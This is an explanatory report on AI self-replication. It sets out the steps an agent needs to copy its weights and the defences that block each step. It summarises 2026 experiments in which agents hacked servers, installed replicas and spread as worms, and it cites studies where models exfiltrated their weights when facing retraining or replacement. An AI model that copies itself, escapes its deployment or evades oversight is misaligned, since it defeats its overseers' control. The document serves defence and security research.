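# Defending against AI self-replication: control of model weights, outbound traffic and GPU machines

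## What does an AI system need in order to copy itself?

In AI self-replication, an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. Computer worms have long spread through networks in a similar way, by copying themselves from one machine to the next. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days. A worm like WannaCry is small and can run on almost any machine with the right flaw. An AI model takes up tens or hundreds of gigabytes, and to do useful work it needs a type of processor that most computers lack. Most defences rely on the fact that copying a model is therefore slower and more conspicuous than copying a worm, and that fewer machines can run the copy.

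Developers can switch off a model that runs only in their own data centre, but once copies run on machines across other people's networks, someone has to find and disable every one. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) showed agents completing the whole self-replication process against deliberately weak servers, so defenders now need to know which steps they can block.

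### The parts of a running agent

A language model's abilities are stored almost entirely in its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Running a model costs far less than training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models. Others keep the weights of their best models, known as closed models, in their own data centres and sell access over the internet.

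The weights file does nothing on its own. An inference server, such as the free program vLLM, loads the weights into memory and answers requests with text. Large models need graphics processors (GPUs) for this, and a computer with enough of them is called a GPU host. Since an inference server only returns text, an agent also needs a harness, which is software that reads the model's output, runs the commands in it, feeds back the results and repeats. A complete copy consists of the weights, an inference server, the harness and the prompt with the agent's instructions. In computer security, a credential is a password, key or token that grants access to a system, and egress is network traffic that leaves a machine or data centre.

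These parts often sit on different computers. Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* describes one computer for the inference server, one for the harness, and one, the execution server, that runs the agent's commands. The separation matters because the phrase "the machine the AI is running on" is ambiguous. When someone runs a Claude agent on a laptop, its commands run on the laptop but the weights stay in Anthropic's data centre, so the agent is no better placed to reach its own weights than any outside hacker.

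### How large the weights are

The size of the file follows from two numbers, the count of parameters (individual weights) and the bits that store each one. Raschka, in *LLM Memory Calculator*, gives the rule:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Many developers release weights at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter. Compressing them to 8 or 4 bits shrinks the file but usually makes the model somewhat worse. At 16 bits, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 27 billion × 2 bytes, or 54 gigabytes (GB). The table applies this calculation to three open-weight models: Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from the Chinese company Alibaba, and GLM-5 from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

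| Model | Parameters | 16 bits (2 bytes) | 8 bits (1 byte) | 4 bits (½ byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB |

The two larger models are mixtures of experts, which means they use only some of their parameters for each token. NVIDIA (2026) lists 10 billion active parameters out of 122 billion, and *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives 40 billion out of 744 billion. This saves computation but does not shrink the file, because, as Raschka points out, every expert has to stay in memory.

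Actual 4-bit files are larger than the table suggests because their makers keep the more sensitive layers at higher precision. The vLLM deployment guide *Qwen/Qwen3.6-27B* lists one such version at about 22 GB, compared with 13.5 GB in the table. vLLM's *zai-org/GLM-5.3* lists about 465 GB for GLM-5.3, a 743-billion-parameter successor to GLM-5. The 122-billion-parameter model that Air and colleagues used was about 119 GB, close to the 8-bit figure. Anyone setting an alarm threshold from these numbers should use the smallest usable version of the model and check the units, because some tools report sizes in gibibytes, which are about 7% larger than gigabytes.

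A model's size also determines what hardware a copy can run on. At 4 bits the 27-billion-parameter model runs on a single GPU with 24 GB of memory, and at 8 bits on one with 40 GB. GLM-5.3 at 8 bits needs a machine with eight data-centre GPUs of 141 GB each, and at 16 bits it needs several machines working together. RAND assumed in 2024 that frontier models would keep growing and that their size would make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. That still holds for the largest models, but much less so for a 22 GB file.

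### The chain of steps

*RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), divides self-replication into four needs: obtaining the weights, getting them running on new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and persisting on those computers without coming back under human control. Air and colleagues recorded eight milestones, from finding the target server to producing a replica (a copy that runs and answers requests). Dividing the process into six steps is more convenient for a defender, because different controls apply to each step.

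| Step | What the system needs | Defences that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain access to a machine | A security flaw, a valid credential, or money to rent a machine | Patching; credentials that expire quickly; segmentation (dividing a network so that one compromised machine reaches few others); identity checks by cloud providers |
| Obtain the weights | Permission to read the file, or a public copy | File permissions; keeping weights off machines where agents run commands |
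| Move or download them | An open network route and enough disk space | A cap on egress at the source; an allowlist (a list of the only permitted sites) at the destination |
| Start an inference server | Free GPU memory and the right to start programs | An allowlist of programs; control over who may start GPU jobs |
| Start the harness | The right to run commands, and a route to the model | An allowlist of programs; blocked connections to unapproved inference servers |
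| Keep running | Time without anyone noticing | Monitoring; fast removal; replacing every credential the agent could have seen |

An AI system must complete every step to copy itself, so blocking any one of them prevents replication. AISI applied the same reasoning to model capabilities: a model that cannot perform every component task probably cannot replicate, though one that can perform them all may still fail to replicate.

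Most steps can be done in more than one way. In a minority of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for model files, instead of copying them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this. A rule against reading the local file would not have stopped those runs. For the first step, a system might rent a machine instead of breaking into one. The models that AISI tested in 2025 handled cloud providers' websites well but failed completely at a simulated identity check. AISI expected later models to pass such checks more easily as image generators improved.

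An attacker can also try again. If a control stops nine attempts in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an AI-driven worm released in a sealed test network. Its individual attacks were fragile, but the copies kept returning to difficult machines until one succeeded. Removing a network route holds up better against repeated attempts than a control that blocks only most of them.

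### Three situations with different defences

The first situation is a closed model inside its developer's data centre. The weights are secret, and the danger is self-exfiltration, in which the model sends its own weights outside the place where it is meant to run. To do this, it must reach a machine that holds the weights and then get a very large file out. Redwood Research considers the crude routes fairly easy to close by keeping weights off the execution server, denying inference servers any outgoing connections, and capping uploads. Once AI systems do most of the work inside a laboratory, Redwood considers changes to the company's own code or infrastructure the likelier route. Reviewing those changes is therefore part of weight security.

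A closed model can also escape control without leaving the data centre. Redwood Research calls this a rogue internal deployment, meaning an agent that runs inside the data centre without the intended safety measures. The agent might run a model on the execution server's own GPUs, or start an unauthorised harness on that server and send queries to the company's regular inference server. The second method creates no new copy of the weights. Egress controls stop neither method, because nothing large leaves the data centre. Preventing the first requires control over who may start programs on GPUs. Monitoring on the inference server should catch blatant cases of the second.

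When an agent runs on an open-weight model, the second step of the chain is open by default, since RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once it is public. The agent may not even need to download anything. In the Palisade set-up, the inference server and the harness ran in the same container, a sealed-off software environment on one machine, with the weights within reach. There is also no provider who could suspend the account. Whoever operates the agent still decides what it may read, which sites it may contact and whether it may open sessions on other machines. These permissions have to provide the protection that secrecy provides for a closed model.

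In the third situation, an outside agent takes over a GPU host at a university or company that may never have deployed an AI agent. Guan and colleagues built this case with an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU. Their worm installed the model on each GPU machine it captured. Infected machines without GPUs, down to small connected devices, ran only the harness and sent their requests to the GPU hosts, so such an outbreak has more infected machines than copies of the weights. The host's owner cannot change the agent's permissions or training and is left with ordinary security applied with GPUs in mind: patching, credential management, segmentation, and a default-deny egress rule, which blocks every outgoing connection that nobody has approved.

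It matters where that rule is enforced, because an agent may be able to alter safeguards inside a machine it has infected. Guan and colleagues saw their agent rewrite its own code several times after failed attempts, and they did not treat any safeguard inside an infected machine as a boundary. They enforced their own default-deny rule from the hypervisor, the layer of software beneath the virtual machines, where the agent had no access.

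The situations can overlap. Air and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, closed models that could not access their own weights, by having them install Qwen on the target machine. This is not strictly self-replication, since the installed model is a different one, but the distinction makes little practical difference to the machine's owner.

### Capability and propensity

A system's capability to copy itself is distinct from its propensity to try without being asked. Air and colleagues measured only capability, since their prompt told the agent to break in and replicate. The Toronto worm likewise spread because its builders designed it to.

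Evidence on whether models will try to copy themselves is thinner and depends heavily on the test set-up. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Within the test, the model then exfiltrated its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Air and colleagues also cite AISI, which had seen no model try to replicate unprompted in its tests, although its measure of replication capability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cautions that misbehaviour in an adversarial test does not establish misbehaviour in deployment.

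Some researchers conclude that an AI system's ability to copy itself gets too much attention. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports a 2025 paper which argued that a system's autonomy, persistence, objectives and access matter far more. This is reasonable for a model acting on its own, but much less so when a person wants a worm, because that person supplies the objective. The owner of a GPU host should therefore assume that a model will try to copy itself. A developer can be somewhat reassured if a model rarely tries, but controls that remove the means of copying are more reliable, and they work whether the cause is a hidden goal, a malicious instruction or a mistake.

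### Theft by people

Weights also need protection from human thieves, such as spies, employees and criminals, who usually want to use the file elsewhere. A thief who owns a data centre can run the stolen model there for as long as they like. A model that exfiltrates itself still has to find a GPU host, start an inference server and stay hidden, so defenders have more chances to stop it after the weights have left.

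Up to that point the two problems look much alike. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI laboratories against the most capable states, class self-exfiltrating models as a distinct insider threat and judge that the mitigations "substantially overlap" with those against states. Their first version adds no measures specific to misaligned AI. Several of its controls serve against both, because they act on the file or the route and do not depend on who is asking:

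- isolated enclaves for the weights, which run only approved and signed code
- a physical limit on outbound bandwidth at the enclave's edge, meant to hold even if other measures fail
- two-party authorisation, under which a sensitive action needs a second person's approval
- processors that keep the weights protected even when the host computer is compromised

Two-party authorisation works against an AI agent only if the second approval comes from a second person. An agent that holds two employees' credentials can give both approvals itself.

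Other measures address only theft by people or only self-copying by models. Double-door entrances and background checks target people, although Pistillo and colleagues propose a rough equivalent of background checks for models, which consists of adversarial testing in the setting where the model will work, followed by continuous monitoring. A model might also start an unauthorised agent on the laboratory's own GPUs, which a thief who wants the file elsewhere has little reason to do. A laboratory that has prepared only for theft may have nobody watching for this.

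## How well can current AI agents copy themselves, and against what defences?

In 2025, AI agents could do many separate parts of self-replication but usually failed at the later ones. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench for AISI, tested five leading models on its 86 tasks, and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat. AISI found the models good at obtaining computing power but much weaker at setting up copies on new machines and keeping access to them. RepliBench scored each task separately, whereas Pan and colleagues tested that year whether agents could make a complete copy of themselves. Air and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues' 70% success rate with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, but point out that the agent had access to the destination machine from the start.

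Three teams went further in 2026. Palisade Research, where Air and several co-authors work, had agents break into GPU servers and copy a model onto them. Researchers from Toronto and Cambridge released a worm into a simulated company network. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested whether models could spread across cheap household devices. No machine in these tests had active defences, so the success rates measure what agents achieve when nobody tries to stop them.

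### Copying a model onto a hacked server

Air and colleagues ran each of their basic trials on a GPU server with two containers, one for the agent and one for its target. The target ran a small web application that the team had written with a single flaw of a common type. Anyone who exploited the flaw could read an administrator login for the underlying machine. One prompt told the agent to break in, take the login and set up a working copy of the model. No human intervened after that, and the harness approved every command the agent issued. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments, using 22 wordings of the prompt.

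With the open-weight models, one agent broke into the target and then started a second agent, which did the copying with a fresh context (the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once). The Claude and GPT agents did everything in one session and installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B rather than their own weights. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The table shows the runs' progress at each step, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

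| Model | Runs | Gained administrator access | Found the weights | Got them onto the target | Started a server | Replica answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 35 | 8 | 4 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 | 42 | 20 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 (33%) |
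| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 27 | 16 | 16 (33%) |

Some of these success rates are much lower when refused runs are included. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, so it succeeded in only 15% of all runs. Opus 4.6 drops from 81% to 72%, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from 19% to 7%. A defender should still plan with the higher figures, which exclude refusals, because an attacker can fine-tune an open-weight model until it stops refusing. The Qwen model also refused 62% of its runs against the first target, none of 114 against the second and 78% against the third, which suggests that refusals depended heavily on details of the task.

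The samples are small as well. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 each succeeded in a third of their runs, with 95% confidence intervals of about 22% to 47% for Qwen3.6-27B and about 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4. A 27-billion-parameter model has plausibly caught up with GPT-5.4 on this task, but 84 runs are too few to establish this. The rise from 2 successes in 36 runs for Opus 4 to 29 in 36 for Opus 4.6 is far too large to be chance.

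The Claude and GPT models broke in easily, gaining administrator access in more than 90% of runs, but the older ones failed at later steps. Opus 4 found the weights in 35 runs but got them onto the target in only 8. GPT-5 moved them in 20 runs and never started a server. GPT-5.4 was much better at moving files, but it started a server in only 12 of the 29 runs in which the weights reached the target. Opus 4.5 started 26 servers, of which only 6 responded.

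The open-weight models failed at different stages. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained administrator access in 30 runs, but its second agent started in only 15 of those and found the weights in 12. Qwen3.6-27B had almost no trouble with the handover or the transfer but failed at the server in 11 of 27 runs. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to transfer timeouts and context overflows, and consider neither a limit of the models' abilities. An attacker could probably fix both with a better harness.

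All of these failures occurred when the agents tried to read the weights file, move it, or start a program on the GPUs, and a defender can control each of those steps. The tests didn't restrict any of them, so the agents failed only because the steps were difficult. If a transfer that times out can end a run, a deliberate limit on traffic should end many more. But the protection from difficulty alone is disappearing. Opus 4.6 lost only one run out of 35 between gaining administrator access and starting a server. Against a model like that, defenders have to block the transfer and the server outright.

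Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6% to 81% took about nine months. Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert quoted by Live Science, considers this rise the new element in the study. The models in the table are no longer the strongest available. Nearly every major laboratory had released a new frontier model in the weeks before Digital Trends published *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* in October.

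#### The chain across four machines

A worm is dangerous because its copies make further copies. To test whether an AI agent could spread this way, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States, copied its weights and harness there and launched the replica. That replica did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next one to a machine in India. Each target had a different flaw, and the original prompt contained no information about the later ones. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and the last replica was still working when the team ended the experiment.

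One long chain succeeded, but other runs suggest that such chains were still rare at the time. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the share of runs that produced a working replica fell from 19% against the first target to 9% against the second and 6% against the third. In a variant where the copying agent also had to launch its successor, 2 of 32 runs worked. The copies were not much worse at hacking, and they gained administrator access in more than 90% of runs against the later targets. Most of their runs failed during the handover, the transfer or the server set-up.

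#### What the targets lacked

Air and colleagues list four defences that their targets lacked: web-application firewalls, which filter malicious requests to a website; rate limits; intrusion detection; and endpoint detection and response, which monitors a machine for suspicious behaviour and can block it. The target web applications also stored a login for the machine they ran on. Real ones rarely do, so an attacker would normally need several more steps to get from the website to the operating system. The agent also had its target's address, and the target had suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues think that finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

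The copying half of the experiment was more realistic. The agents used general-purpose harnesses, chose how to move the weights, and installed standard software on ordinary rented machines. Nobody had trained or tuned the models for the task. The 81% is therefore weak evidence of how often Opus 4.6 would get into a well-defended server, but decent evidence of what would happen if it did.

### A worm in a simulated company network

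Guan and colleagues tested the search for targets, which the Palisade experiment had left out. Their network had 33 virtual machines, ranging from old Windows servers to small connected devices. Of these, 28 had no GPU and 5 stood in for GPU hosts. The worm started on one machine with no information about the others and had seven days to spread. The team repeated this 15 times. Because the worm could rewrite its own code, the researchers did not rely on its logs and probed each machine directly to confirm that a copy was running.

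On average the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and left a running copy on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The copies spanned about five generations, and seven in the longest cases. The spread slowed as only the difficult machines remained, and about a dozen were still uninfected after a week, even though each had at least one planted flaw and no defences.

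The agent failed most often when breaking in. It correctly identified the vulnerability in 82% of attempts, but only 44% of exploitation attempts succeeded. In two thirds of the failures, it chose a suitable method but wrote faulty code. Once it controlled a machine, it set up a copy of itself 88% of the time. Guan and colleagues counted a machine as fully compromised only if the worm had administrator rights, but they note that the worm could often copy itself without those rights. Taking administrator rights away from ordinary services would therefore limit the damage but not reliably stop the spread.

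These results came from an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on one 80 GB GPU. Much of the success came from the harness, which split the attack into phases, kept notes on every machine and supplied hacking guidance when relevant. The model kept making syntax errors when it wrote its own installation commands, so the team gave it ready-made tools for packaging and launching a copy. The 88% result therefore reflects the model and those tools together. The need for such tools doesn't offer defenders much protection, because an attacker has to build them only once.

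The copies also shared every password they found, so one copy could use a password elsewhere moments after another had found it. A password that opened several machines was therefore far more useful to this worm than it would be to an agent working alone.

Guan and colleagues placed newly disclosed flaws on three more machines. The flaws became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended, and the harness supplied the public information about them. The agent gained administrator access in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). Worms such as WannaCry relied on a fixed set of flaws, so patching those flaws was enough to stop them. This worm could exploit a new flaw within days of its publication, which leaves administrators much less time to install the patch.

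In the study's main experiments, the worm copied its harness from machine to machine but never had to install the model, which greatly limits what they show about defences against moving weights. The team had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at once, so every copy sent its requests to a shared pool of GPUs. These experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether an egress limit would have slowed the worm down. A separate test with real GPUs attached did cover installing the model, and 22 of 32 attempts (69%) succeeded. According to Guan and colleagues, the shared pool did not inflate the number of machines reached, because the worm could always fall back on an earlier inference server, but it may have made the spread faster.

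None of the machines ran endpoint detection, antivirus software or an active firewall, and the network's owner collected logs but did not act on them. A real company also has many properly patched machines, so a worm would have to find the weak ones among them. However, the researchers deliberately did not teach their worm to hide, and a criminal would. An ordinary company with some monitoring would probably have stopped this version of the worm early, but it is less clear whether it would have stopped one designed to avoid notice.

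### Cheap household devices

Both studies depended on GPU hosts, and relatively few machines on the internet are suitable. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which looks at TV boxes, smart ovens and other connected devices with weak security, a far larger group of targets. Tom's Hardware gives the fullest account in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Anthropic ran separate experiments on setting up a model, running it on weak hardware and spreading it over a network.

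In the set-up test, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, started an inference server on eight of nine types of hardware. The nine included Apple computers, small NVIDIA boards and a Google processor. A conventional worm, by contrast, works only on systems its author prepared for. Digital Trends adds that the success rate rose from 45% to 84% over five generations when each agent could read notes left by its predecessors. Removing a copy after it has passed on its notes therefore doesn't remove what it learned from later copies.

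The hardware test showed how slow such a system would be. Gemma4-26B-A4B has 26 billion parameters, which take up about 13 GB at 4 bits, but the researchers' TV boxes cost about $55 each and had 4 GB of memory. They therefore spread the model across 15 boxes, which together generated 0.39 tokens a second. Anthropic estimated that, at that speed, the model would need 71 to 150 hours to set up an inference server on a new device. Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours, whereas conventional malware can start within seconds.

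Only the network test involved something like a spreading worm. Anthropic used eight rented Google Cloud machines that imitated Android devices, each with a debugging port that accepted commands without a password. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, ran on a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundredth its size, on each target, so it did not copy itself. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models stronger than GLM-5.2 could also complete it.

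The open port left the agent with almost nothing to break into. Anthropic called the result an "upper bound on real-world success", as quoted in *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) on Freedom Bunker, a partisan site otherwise hostile to the company. The experiments did not show any model replicating through commercial data centres.

Every model that could complete the sequence was therefore far too large for the devices. Anthropic expects this to change soon. It extended the historical trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, and projected that a model with at most 30 billion parameters could reach the required level by the end of 2026.

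There are two reasons to treat that date with caution. First, the projection assumes that a small model with the same general ability as GLM-5.2 would be as good at replication. The Palisade results do not fit such a simple relation, since Qwen3.6-27B did better than a previous-generation model more than four times its size. Second, the projection covers only capability, and a model that reached the threshold on schedule would still run just as slowly on a TV box. On GPU servers, a model has already reached the threshold. Qwen3.6-27B, which has fewer than 30 billion parameters, copied itself in a third of the runs it did not refuse.

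Anthropic also calculated how much computing power a botnet the size of Kimwolf, which infected more than two million devices at its peak, could supply. If every 15 devices ran one copy of Gemma, about 133,000 copies would generate roughly 52,000 tokens a second in total. Anthropic estimated that this matches the output of about 40 NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPUs. Tom's Hardware finds that unimpressive for a botnet that size, and that seems right. An attacker who wanted computing power would gain more from a few poorly guarded GPU servers than from a very large network of hijacked TV boxes.

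A worm would not have to put a model on every device, though. Anthropic points out that conventional code could handle the routine work and call a model only when something unexpected happened. The Toronto worm worked in a similar way, with a few GPU hosts doing the reasoning for many weaker machines. Household devices seem more likely to be used this way than to run models themselves.

### How realistic are the tests?

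Each study simplified a different part of the problem.

| | Air and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Agent knew the address | Worm searched the network | Agent scanned a small test network |
| Breaking in | One planted flaw per target | At least one planted flaw on every machine | Open port without a password |
| Model installed | Qwen, by Qwen itself or by a Claude or GPT agent | None in the main runs; 22 of 32 attempts in a separate test | Llama 3.1 8B, by the much larger GLM-5.2 |
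| Active defences | None | None | None |

Some security experts doubt that the results justify alarm. Live Science's headline on the Palisade study said that experts thought it too soon to panic. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make". In remarks quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026), he called Anthropic's post an interesting technical paper but saw "vendor exaggeration" in it. Other sceptics argued that models are too large to move efficiently and could not find enough computing power to operate independently. In Engadget's *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) judged the threat less novel than it seems.

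Air and colleagues themselves list the defences missing from their tests, and Guan and colleagues call the density of vulnerable machines in theirs artificial. Anthropic wrote in October, in a passage quoted by NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". People disagree mainly about how much weight to give the trend. Those who focus on what the agents did in 2026 see a slow, noisy attack that basic security would often stop, while others expect agents to overcome the remaining obstacles as they have overcome earlier ones since 2025.

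Martin's objection is strong against the network of TV boxes he was discussing. Such a network needs days for each new installation, which makes it a poor tool for an attacker, and Anthropic has commercial reasons to stress the dangers of open-weight models because it competes with the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2. But his objection hardly applies to the GPU server, where the model fits on the hardware, a copy takes about an hour, and the evidence comes from teams outside Anthropic. Model size is also less of an obstacle to copying at 27 billion parameters than at 744 billion, although the transfer can still reveal the agent.

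None of the three teams repeated its experiment with defences switched on, which weakens all three studies. If Palisade had added an egress limit or endpoint detection to half of its targets, the results would show how much each one helps. Instead, defenders have to infer where defences would work best from where agents failed without them. That inference is fairly safe for controls that remove a route, since an agent cannot send weights over a connection that does not exist. It is much weaker for detection, which depends on someone noticing the copy and reacting in time.

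Outside experts were divided about the wider risk. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told reporters he found it worrying that an AI system could become a worm that improvises ways into new devices, even though Anthropic's tests were controlled. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it reasonable to take the possibility seriously after three months of revelations about rogue AI activity. Cyprus Mail reports that she also said nobody yet knows how likely it is, and that it is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

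For most owners of GPU machines, the state of their own servers matters more than the chance of a worldwide outbreak. The test targets were unpatched, unmonitored and able to connect to anything, much like a research group's GPU server that runs an old web application and whose logs no one reads. The published success rates may be close to what an attacker would achieve after getting into such a machine, but they are likely far too high for a patched server with restricted outbound traffic and working detection.

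### Attempts without instructions

Success rates from agents told to replicate do not show how often a model would try on its own initiative. Experiments on that question have given very different answers, depending on the situation in which researchers placed the model. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's assessment of current models, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), treats self-replication as one of five major risks.

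Air and colleagues cite two studies in which models tried to copy themselves. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that their developer would replace them. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), Zhang and colleagues put language models under operational pressure and gave them access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers whose management software can start programs on any of them. More than half of the models tried to replicate.

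That share is much higher than AISI's tests would suggest, where no model tried to replicate unprompted. One possible explanation is that starting another copy of a program is a normal way to keep a service running on a cluster, so a model might do it to finish its work rather than to escape. Whatever the motive, the extra copies use the same GPUs and take the same effort to remove. If an operator has already given an agent on a cluster the right to start programs on other machines, the agent can replicate without finding a flaw or stealing a login.

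## Which files and permissions should an AI agent have?

An AI agent can use a model through an inference server without having permission to read the weights file. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its job requires. For most agents, that means no access to weights and no permission to start or rent machines that could run a copy of the model.

An incident at Anthropic shows why giving people access to a model is safer than giving them its weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The flaw had been open for several weeks when an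 outsider tipped Anthropic off in April 2026, and the company contained the incident within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. If the contractors had copied them, Anthropic could not have stopped them from running the model.

### Restricting access to the weights

RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, recommends that a laboratory restrict access to its weights by first limiting the number of copies. It should keep them in a few centrally managed locations, such as one each for training, research and production, on machines that do nothing else. Employees can't make extra copies for convenience. A forgotten copy on a shared disk would defeat the other protections, because a thief needs only the worst-protected copy. Palisade's tests showed that agents can be good at finding such files.

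The next step is to encrypt the weights and keep the keys in a separate key management system that releases them only to authenticated users and programs. A stolen disk or stray backup is then unreadable. Encryption helps less on the inference server, which has to decrypt the weights to use them, so an intruder with administrator rights may be able to read the weights from memory. At its higher security levels, RAND therefore recommends keeping the key only inside a protected area of the processor that runs nothing but audited, signed code.

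Some developers also want to run confidential models on their customers' machines, where the customer controls everything else. Siddique's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (Agentic AI Foundation, September 2026) proposes storing the conditions for releasing the weights in a file beside the model. The serving program must first pass attestation by supplying cryptographic evidence of the machine's hardware and software. If one measurement differs from the approved version, the decision to release the weights can change. An agent that installed its own inference server on such a machine should therefore get only an encrypted file.

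Even authorised staff shouldn't be able to read the file directly, because anyone who can read it can copy it. RAND accepts three alternatives:

- Staff call a few functions that the security team has checked. One takes text and returns text. Others let researchers fine-tune the model without seeing its weights.
- Staff run any code they like next to the weights, but only a small amount of data can leave, for example 400 kilobytes an hour.
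- Staff work freely with the weights in a closed room, on computers with no outside connection, and carry no electronic devices in or out.

The functions are hard to check because even one that returns a single weight at a time can leak the whole model if a program calls it once for every weight. At 100,000 calls a second, copying all 27 billion weights of a mid-sized model would take about three days. RAND also warns against letting users supply their own loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors in training, because an engineer could use the scores to work out the weights.

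Two-party authorisation covers the actions that these interfaces cannot make safe. Under RAND's scheme, several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each full copy of the weights. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, including the interface's own code, since anyone who can edit the interface can remove its limits. RAND also suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code with limited output, at most 50 should have access to the closed room and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Some of the experts thought weights could not be secure unless the total with access fell to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable.

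To keep an AI agent from giving both of these approvals itself, the second should require something the agent cannot copy, such as a physical security key that someone has to touch. RAND's higher levels also require a waiting period of at least 24 hours for changes to the interface code, mainly to stop an attacker who controls several employees' devices from pushing a change through overnight. The delay would be just as useful against an agent that works while the staff are asleep.

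Finally, the laboratory logs every access to the weights, and the log allows new entries but no edits. RAND's fourth security level protects the logs with hardware that passes data in only one direction, so an intruder cannot erase the evidence. It also requires an alert for any interaction with the weights outside a short list of known uses. If each agent works under its user's name, its reads look the same in the logs as the employee's.

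### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted these measures and many others into five security levels by which attackers each level should stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption, restricted access and an access log |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Storage on servers only; separate key management; logs nobody can edit |
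| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders | Few copies; narrow interfaces; two-party authorisation |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Output limits in hardware; confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in use |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or devices that cannot output the weights |

An agent with a login inside the laboratory is in much the same position as an insider. RAND's second security level doesn't cover insiders, so a laboratory needs at least the third for its defences to address such an agent. Even at that level, limiting the number of people with access gives little assurance if each of them can run dozens of agents under a personal account, so the laboratory has to count the agents too.

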